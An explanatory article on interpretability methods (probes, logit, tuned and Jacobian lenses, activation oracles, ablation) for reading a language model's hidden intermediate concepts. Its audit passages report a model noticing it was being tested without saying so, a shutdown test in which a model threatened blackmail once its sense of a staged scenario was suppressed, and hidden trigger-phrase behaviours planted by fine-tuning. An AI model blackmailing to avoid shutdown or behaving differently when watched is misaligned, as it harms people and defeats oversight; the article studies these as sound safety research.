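# Visible intermediate concepts in neural networks and whether they reveal the model's actual reasoning

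## What an intermediate concept is and what it would mean for it to reveal reasoning

An intermediate concept is one that a neural network needs to get from its input to its answer but that appears in neither. For example, a capable language model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. A person would first work out that the animal is a spider. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word, but researchers now have tools that find "spider" among the numbers a model computes in between. "Spider" may be a step the model took to reach 8, or it may correctly describe the animal in the prompt without having played any part in producing the answer. Distinguishing these possibilities is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations.

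A chain of thought is text that a model writes before it answers. Anyone can read it, and the model takes it back in as input. An intermediate concept exists only in the network's internal numbers, and a model can represent one without writing about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws the same contrast.

### How a transformer gets from text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the text the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out encoding little besides which token stands at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream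 and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. For example, it can add information from the vector at "webs" to the vector at "is". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and often looks up facts. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

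An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and the activation space is the space of all values it could take at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

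In the spider prompt, the next word depends on the activation at "is". That vector encodes little more than the word "is" at the first layer, but by the last layer it has to give "8" a higher score than anything else. Somewhere in between, attention must have brought in information about legs and about an animal that spins webs. The architecture does not require that information to take the form of "spider".

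### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of numbers, with hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such lists as opaque to a human reader. Looking for the one number that stands for "spider" is mostly hopeless, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically.

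Researchers look for concepts as directions in activation space. This follows the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, such as some amount of "spider", some of "legs" and some of "the next word is a number". In the classic example from word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Storing concepts as directions is practical because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick out a direction in one step.

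A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. To study how a network might represent the extra concepts, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra ones at angles other than ninety degrees. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference matters less when features are rare, because neighbours seldom occur together.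 As an example of the scale in a real model, *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many features can be packed into a given number of dimensions. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. Then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store every feature as a direction and read each one back, within a fixed error, as a weighted sum. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that weighted-sum readouts cannot use far fewer dimensions, whereas an unrestricted decoder needs only about k log(m/k). So when k is large enough, a layer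 can store all its concepts as directions even though no set of weighted sums can recover them all.

The same work distinguishes the vector that the model adds when the concept "spider" is present from the vector that best measures the concept, though people tend to call both "the direction for spider". The two can differ, so a reading of "spider" depends on the measuring vector as well as on the model. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the model writes "spider" as (1, 0) and "legs" as (0.6, 0.8). An activation with 2 units of spider and 3 units of legs is then (3.8, 2.4). Measuring along the spider vector gives 3.8, almost twice the true amount, because "legs" adds 1.8 to the reading. Measuring with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "legs", gives the correct value, 3.8 − 1.8 = 2.

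All of this is provisional. Barez and colleagues list linear representation and superposition among the field's unproven hypotheses. They cite cases where networks represent things in ways that no single direction captures, and note that methods for extracting interpretable features can find such features even where there is no superposition.

### Three claims about "spider"

When someone reports that a model "had spider in mind", the report could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

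The weakest claim is that "spider" is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from an activation. This is true for this prompt: Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation tends to push the model towards saying them. But "spins webs" appears so often in text about spiders that training a network to predict words could lead it to represent "spider" whatever the question is. The same network might also have learned from quiz questions to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to 8, in which case "spider" would be decodable but play no part in producing the answer. Anthropic compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Some quantities can even be decoded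 from an untrained network. In the small transformer studied in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), some of those that looked like steps of an algorithm were already highly decodable before training.

A stronger claim is that the model causally uses "spider" to reach its answer. This requires that altering the activation change the answer in the way the concept's role predicts, since enough damage to any activation will change the answer somehow. If the model uses "spider" as the animal whose legs it counts, then replacing it with "ant" should produce 6, as Gurnee and colleagues found.

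One case in the spider prompt shows the gap between these two claims without an experiment. After the last layer, a readout of the activation at the word "webs" might well find "spider". But no attention remains to carry information from "webs" to "is", so that activation cannot affect the 8. Twenty layers earlier, the whole answer could depend on the same concept at the same word.

A model can use information that is hard to read from its activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example from vision. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count black shapes in an image, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, they took the activation at a shape in a two-shape image and used it to replace the activation at the same shape in an image where that shape stood alone. The model's count went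 from 1 to 2, although the second image still showed one shape. Yet probes (small classifiers trained to predict the count from the activations) did poorly on those same middle-layer activations. In the final layers, probes predicted the count from the activations at the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations didn't change the model's count. The network is small and the task artificial, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. In the spider case, the model might store the animal in a form that a given readout misses and still depend on it completely.

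The strongest claim, completeness, is that the concepts a model uses add up to its reasoning. Suppose that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all readable, and that changing each has the predicted effect. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a list shows which concepts are present but not how they are bound together. The same three words would fit a model answering how many legs a spider has and a model answering which eight-legged animal spins webs, although the reasoning runs in opposite directions. The list also leaves out how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider". A direct association between webs, legs and 8 could also contribute to the normal answer alongside the route through "spider", and a strong enough replacement of "spider" with "ant" would override that association. Barez and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of mechanistic explanations, because an analysis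 can find a real causal pathway without establishing whether it is sufficient or one of several working together.

Completeness requires that the model's concepts play a causal role in its reasoning. A model's reasoning could consist entirely of well-defined concepts even if current tools can't identify some of them.

### What a reader of hidden activity can conclude

These distinctions now matter in practice because what models write is becoming a less informative record of their thinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team now worries that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its output or written reasoning. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Reading activations can reveal some of what the text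 omits. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into sentences and found cases where it had registered that it was being evaluated but had not said so.

How much an auditor needs to show about such a reading depends on how they want to use it. If they only want to raise an alarm, it can be enough that the concept is decodable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes that many of the features a probe relies on most are diagnostic readouts and do not drive the model's behaviour. Such features can still be used in an alarm as long as they keep occurring together with the behaviour, but this may stop when the inputs change or someone retrains the model.

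Showing that a concept explains a behaviour takes more evidence than finding it in a readout. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, and the readout showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. That evidence alone could not establish whether the model behaved well because it had recognised a staged scenario, or whether contrived emails simply bring those words up. The researchers therefore suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words and reran the scenario. The model then threatened blackmail in some runs, which is evidence that its good behaviour had depended in part on recognising the test.

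The most demanding use is to conclude that a model has no harmful plan because a reading of its hidden activity shows nothing alarming. That conclusion is justified only if the reading is complete, and Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim completeness for their method. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, the model might carry it out automatically, without using the concepts that the lens can read. The lens could also miss an idea that a plan depends on if the vocabulary has no single token for it, even though the model represents the idea.

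## Methods that turn hidden activity into words

A readout turns an activation into something a person can read, such as a yes or no about a single concept, a ranked list of words, or several sentences of prose. A yes-or-no tool can only find what a researcher thought to look for. A tool that writes prose can reveal concepts nobody expected, but it can also describe concepts that aren't in the activation.

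### Probes

To build a probe for "spider", a researcher runs the model on many texts, some about spiders and some not, and saves the activation h from one layer for each text. Training then finds a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is close to +1 for the spider texts and −1 for the others. The probe labels a new activation "spider" if w · h + b is positive.

However, w picks up any difference between the two sets of texts. If the spider texts came from biology books and the rest from newspapers, the probe may detect biology instead of spiders. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *A Bag of Concepts*. Their probe had to identify whether a person in a sentence was the doer or the recipient of an action, like the doctor and the nurse in "the doctor treated the nurse". English usually puts the doer first, so a probe could score well just by detecting word order.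 They therefore wrote sentences that put each person first and second in both roles, and they tested the probe on pairs of people that were not in its training data.

A probe can also compute a concept that the model has not yet computed. Suppose a layer stores "animal" and "spins webs" but the model has not yet combined them. A probe with several layers of its own could combine them and predict "spider" very accurately. This is one reason to prefer linear probes like the one above. Researchers can also run control tasks to see how much a probe learns by itself.

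Someone also has to choose a probe's concept beforehand. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and read its activations with their lens, they found the words "halfway" and "done". Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for "halfway".

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It takes the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

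logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the activation at layer l, and norm is the rescaling the model always applies just before unembedding. The result is the next-word prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026) shows the top words at layers 15 to 30 of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of these layers, the top words are vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

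The method assumes that the model stores a concept along the same direction at every layer, but nothing in training enforces this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with W_U. Earlier layers can use whatever direction suits the computation that follows. The paper also describes problems that Belrose and colleagues found in 2023: the readings are biased towards certain words, they are unreliable in early layers, and the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

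The logit lens reads activations as next-word predictions, so it is a little surprising that it ever shows an intermediate concept when the next word is "eight". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's request, offers a best guess at the reason, though the mechanism has not been established. On this account, when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else at the word "Jordan", before it is clear which of these facts will matter. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it is efficient to keep the concept in one standard direction that all of them can read. One common use of a concept is to output the word for it, which would pull the standard direction towards the output direction.

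### The tuned lens and sparse autoencoders

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to improve on the logit lens. It applies the unembedding to A_l h_l + b_l instead of to the hidden state h_l, using a separate matrix A_l and offset b_l for each layer l. Training adjusts A_l and b_l until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The tuned lens is good at revealing a model's output early but poor at revealing how the model reaches it. Gurnee and colleagues used a question about the colour of Mars that does not name the planet. The tuned lens shows the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" also appears at some layers, but ranked below the answer.

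In the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix has almost no effect there, and that its whole advantage over the logit lens as a predictor comes from the offset b_l. The offset is the same for every input, so it can't show what the model is doing with a particular one.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that doesn't rely on the model's vocabulary. It learns a large dictionary of directions, and any activation can be closely approximated by adding up a few of them. These directions can represent ideas that no single word covers, but they come without names. A person or a language model has to label each one by looking at the texts where it is most active, and the label may be wrong. Training a dictionary is also expensive, which *J-Space* describes as a barrier outside large laboratories.

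### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It measures what the model would be more likely to say, immediately or later in the text, if an activation were slightly stronger.

Take the activation h_l,t at layer l and position t, and change one of its numbers slightly. The later layers pass the change on and attention spreads it forward, so the final activation h_final,t' shifts a little at every position t' from t onwards. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t is a table of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

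J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t]

The average covers a thousand ordinary texts of 128 tokens each, all the positions t in them, and all the positions t' at or after t. A reading is then

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The single matrix J_l stands in for all the layers after l. If it were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer, a row of W_U J_l, and the word ranks high when the activation points strongly that way. (The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions can add up to.)

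Computing J_l takes one backward pass through the network for each dimension of the residual stream, repeated for each text. This is needed only once per model, and afterwards each reading takes one matrix multiplication. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

On the Gemma spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows any similar word. At layer 25, the list shifts to "legs" and "claws". The readings can also be unrelated to the next word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively deeper layers. It switched to "edly", the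 rest of the word the model was copying, only in the last layers.

#### Why the J-lens averages

A Jacobian from a single text accurately describes the activation's effect in that text, but it can suggest the wrong word for the concept. Suppose a text says to answer "B" if the animal is a spider. Strengthening the "spider" activation then makes the model more likely to write "B". In other texts the same change has other effects, but it also makes the word "spider" more likely across texts, and averaging the Jacobians keeps this shared effect.

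Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length 1, they show that the size of the lens's response is a product:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of v's effect on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. If strengthening a direction pushes the final activation one way in half the texts and equally far the opposite way in the other half, ρ_c is zero and the lens can't detect that direction, however large its effect is in each text.

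Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up concepts that the model has stored for later. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but fairly likely to appear a few words later. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the lens that count only the effect at the current position, and Nanda notes that these are only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from the later positions. But averaging also largely cancels out information whose effect reverses from one position to the next, possibly including whether a noun or a verb is due, while the topic of a document survives.

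Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians used to compute it. They show this in four open models, where the average Jacobians have quite different singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors) from the individual ones. The lens therefore describes what an activation tends to do in general, and researchers need to intervene to find out what it does in a particular prompt.

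### Why a regression runs ahead and a Jacobian does not

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but the tuned lens shows "red" where the J-lens shows "Mars". According to Nanda, this is because the tuned lens is essentially a regression. It predicts what the final layer usually contains given an earlier activation, including whatever the model computes in between. If texts about France usually end up with "Paris" in the final layer, the regression learns to predict "Paris" from "France". The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect of making "France" very slightly stronger. Such a small change does not set off the further computation that leads to "Paris", so the J-lens shows what the activation contains now.

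For example, suppose "France" has strength 0 in most texts and strength 4 in texts about France, and a later layer adds 4 units of "Paris" whenever "France" is above 2. "Paris" rises from 0 to 4 as "France" does, so a regression gives a slope of 1. The regression therefore counts an activation with 4 units of "France" as also having 4 units of "Paris", although the later layer hasn't added any "Paris" yet. But raising "France" slightly, from 4 to 4.01 or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't change "Paris". The Jacobian entry is therefore 0 in every text, so the average is also 0 and the J-lens shows only "France".

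How closely the average Jacobian matches the slope of the best linear regression depends on how activations are distributed. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that the two would be equal if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). In the example, a bell curve would put a few texts right at the threshold of 2, where a tiny increase in "France" switches "Paris" on. The enormous slopes in those texts would raise the average to the regression's value. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

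The two lenses give different readings in practice, so Nanda's distinction seems to hold well enough to be useful. It is not absolute, because the J-lens would also show "Paris" early if a later layer turned "France" into "Paris" in strict proportion in every text. The different readings may also partly reflect the lenses' targets, since the tuned lens aims only at the next word while the J-lens also covers later ones.

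### How well the lenses find known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts, described in the table. They knew which unstated concept the model should need for each prompt. Most of the examples come from a similar collection in *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026).

| Prompt set | Example | Concept to find | Lead of J-lens over logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
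| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | modest |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers holding up their phones | fame | modest |
| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small | substantial |
| Order of operations | A calculation with several steps | a partial result | substantial |
| Poetry | First line of a couplet, about a wagging tail, ending in "fog" | dog | substantial |
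| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant | substantial |

For each prompt, they chose one position and read it at every layer. They counted the concept as recovered if it was among the top k words at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. To avoid depending on one value of k, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

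The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, because the next token at the positions tested there is a full stop or a line break, and a lens that predicts the next token will show that. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was the worst. When the researchers altered the lenses' directions, those from the J-lens had larger effects on the answer.

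The logit lens performed fairly well, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend it as a practical tool. From about 62% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, it increasingly shows the same content as the J-lens. The J-lens is most useful a little earlier, from about 38% to 58%, where the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" on the Mars prompt. None of the three methods gives meaningful readings in the first third of the network, and all three show the next word in the last few layers.

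The pass@k measure hides some of the J-lens's advantage because it counts a hit at any layer, and Nanda points out that most intermediates are probably still present in the late layers, where the logit lens works well. The measure also makes it easy for any lens to score a hit. Gurnee and colleagues generally report on 25 layers, so with k = 10 a concept can appear in up to 250 places, and the researchers know which word they are looking for, while someone auditing a model doesn't. *J-Space* makes a similar point about its own Gemma example, where a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the answer.

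Some J-lens readings make no sense to anyone, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they fail to recognise. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to work out what fine-tuning had changed in a model, it returned the same unrelated words at many layers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, had a similar problem with models that take images as input, where the same few words ranked above the name of the object for different photographs. They avoided this by subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before each reading.

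Model size may matter as well. Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *J-Lens* reports that an attempt on the much smaller GPT-2 failed. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

### Refinements of the J-lens

Several groups have tried to make the average less noisy. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position in a text affects each later one, using the squared size of the Jacobian between the two, which they call the pair's energy. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs had most of the energy. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues treated the remaining pairs as noise and left them out of the average.

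They scored the result by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was in the top ten. Averaged over the six kinds of task, the score rose from 18.7 with all pairs to 22.1 with the top 20%, and fell to 16.5 with the top 1%. But on multihop questions, such as the spider prompt, the filter didn't help (16.6 with all pairs, 16.4 with the top 20%).

The R-lens of Blank and colleagues changes the backward pass instead. Backpropagation works out the Jacobian layer by layer from the end of the network, so errors can build up on the way to the early layers. The R-lens borrows three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing which inputs a network's output depends on. The first two rules treat the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the curved part of the MLP's activation function as constants. The third applies where the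 MLP multiplies two signals together, and splits the credit evenly between them instead of counting it twice. These rules don't change the model's own computation, but the lens no longer averages a true derivative, so an R-lens reading is not strictly a first-order effect.

The gain was greater on larger models, and Blank and colleagues found none on the smallest models they tried. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only from layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether early J-lens readings are noisy because the early layers hold nothing a lens could read or because the J-lens fails there. These results suggest that the noise comes at least partly from the J-lens.

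Seeing "Japan" at layer 2 is weak evidence of reasoning, though. If models look up everything they know about an entity when they first read it, as in Nanda's account of Michael Jordan, then "Japan" could appear at the word "sushi" regardless of how the sentence continued.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe the J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which combines relevance rules with a more selective average. It sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and adds up the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose these weights so that the lens would bring out the unstated step in practice questions, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Petrowitsch and colleagues then used the lens to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, such as talking about whales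 when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. When applied to the change in a model's weights, the J++-lens ranked a telltale word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 tests. Because the J++-lens was fitted to show intermediate steps, its results are slightly weaker evidence that a model takes them. Eight weights per layer leave little room for this bias, but the plain J-lens has none of it.

#### Concepts longer than one token

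All these lenses have one direction per vocabulary token, so they have no single direction for a concept whose name takes two tokens. For the emails from the blackmail test, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", and a reader had to recognise "black" as the start of "blackmail".

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens uses a different method to identify whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The result is a direction for each word, including "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", which the lens can identify whole. But like the tuned lens, it learns from what usually comes next, and it sometimes shows the answer too early in the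 same way. This fits Nanda's account of why regressions show answers too early.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which doesn't rely on a fixed word list. It takes words from the J-lens ranking as possible beginnings and has the model complete each one into a phrase, using the original prompt as context. It then derives a vector for each phrase and scores how well it matches the activation. For a prompt describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

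The completion step has access to the prompt, so "hole" may come from the prompt rather than the activation. Given the right first token, the model supplied the whole phrase in 89.9% of cases. Only the scoring step links the phrase to the activation. When Gong and colleagues made sure the right phrase was among the candidates, this step ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens.

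### Tools that write sentences about an activation

A language model can also describe activations in prose. Methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into a new prompt and have the model describe what the activation represents. Gong and colleagues note that familiar word associations can then override the activation. An activation oracle is a model trained specifically to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the model computing here?"

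A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and generates an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards both models when the estimate is close to the original. The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activation if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier.

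In a 2026 evaluation, researchers tested whether such tools can reveal hidden mathematical reasoning. They gave open models about 900 competition problems, ranging from US middle-school to Hungarian high-school level, made them answer immediately without writing any working, and then read the tools' descriptions of the models' activations. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, given the activations over the problem text, reliably produced a convincing chain of steps ending in the right answer. It did so about as often on problems that Qwen3-8B itself had got badly wrong.

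An account of how Qwen3 reached its answer should end in that answer. The oracle most likely solved the problem itself and presented its solution as a report of Qwen3's reasoning. The activations over the problem's text contain enough information to recover the problem, and the oracle is a language model that can do school mathematics. It can also write out its steps, an advantage over Qwen3, which had to answer at once. Even without the activations over the problem's text, the oracle sometimes wrote fluent reasoning about an invented problem.

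The researchers could not rule out the same thing for NLAs, despite the reconstruction test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and ten sample descriptions, and had it invent descriptions of activations it had never received. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good as the real one. A low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that a description contains any information beyond the problem statement.

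The reconstructions were also too coarse to capture the details of a calculation. In one problem, the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup. For all three models they tested (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B), the average of the activations was closer to each activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The Gemma NLA still captured some of the differences between prices.

On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the descriptions written before Gemma gave a correct answer contained at least a hint of reasoning that could have led to that answer, compared with 14% before wrong answers. The descriptions would show this pattern if the tool rebuilt the reasoning from the problem, since sensible steps tend to lead to the right answer. They would also show it if they captured real reasoning and Gemma worked out the problems it got right but guessed at the others. Models of this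 size may also do little hidden reasoning on such problems, so even a perfect tool would find little.

One description did seem to catch a specific mistake. It mentioned the smallest Carmichael number (a kind of number that resembles a prime), which was Gemma's wrong answer. But when the researchers gave Gemma only the problem and the wrong answer and asked it to make up a description, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 out of 10 attempts.

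Gurnee and colleagues designed their oracle lens to make invented descriptions less likely. In an NLA the two models are trained together, so the reconstructor can learn to use ungrounded text. The oracle lens first trains its reconstructor to turn phrases into template-lens vectors, then freezes it. A second model proposes phrases, and a weighted sum of their vectors has to approximate the activation. On the blackmail emails this produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". The phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations (after the same correction as in the template lens), considerably less than an NLA achieves, but Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the method confabulates less. Problems that the model gets wrong would be a good test of this, because a faithful description should lead to the model's wrong answer.

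## Interventions that test whether a concept is used, and how they can mislead

An intervention changes an activation partway through a run, and the remaining layers then use the changed version. Interventions differ in what they can establish, and for the spider prompt we need to distinguish three possibilities.

The concept "spider" is necessary if the model can't answer 8 without it. A concept is sufficient if putting it into an activation produces the matching answer, such as 6 for "ant", with the rest of the run unchanged. "Spider" mediates the effect of the words "spins webs" if those words affect the answer through "spider". If the model also associates webs and legs directly with 8, "spider" could be sufficient for the answer without being necessary.

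### Ablation and amnesic probing

Ablation removes a concept to see whether the answer suffers. If v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h' = h − (v · h) v

which has nothing left along v. If performance drops, the model needed something along that direction, so ablation is a test of necessity.

*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), introduced an early form of this test for BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the same property along another. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used from BERT's activations, and repeated this with new probes until one did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations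 to BERT's word-prediction step.

Removing hundreds of directions would damage any model, so the experiments included controls that removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
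| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and the random control did nearly as badly. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline, which shows why the random control has to use the same number of directions. On average, a random subspace with k of d dimensions captures a fraction k/d of the squared gradient of the model's loss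 (its prediction error), which is 76% for 585 of 768 dimensions.

Removing a property from a model's activations can also remove others that tend to occur with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label for the removed property to each activation and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to about 93% or higher for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

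Phrase starts gave the most surprising result. A probe could detect them well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing information about them did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points from 57.7%, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out the word from context.

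Ablation can also remove the answer along with the intermediate concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without this precaution, the ablation could have removed the answer "8" directly, and the model's failure could have looked like evidence that it needed the intermediate concept "spider".

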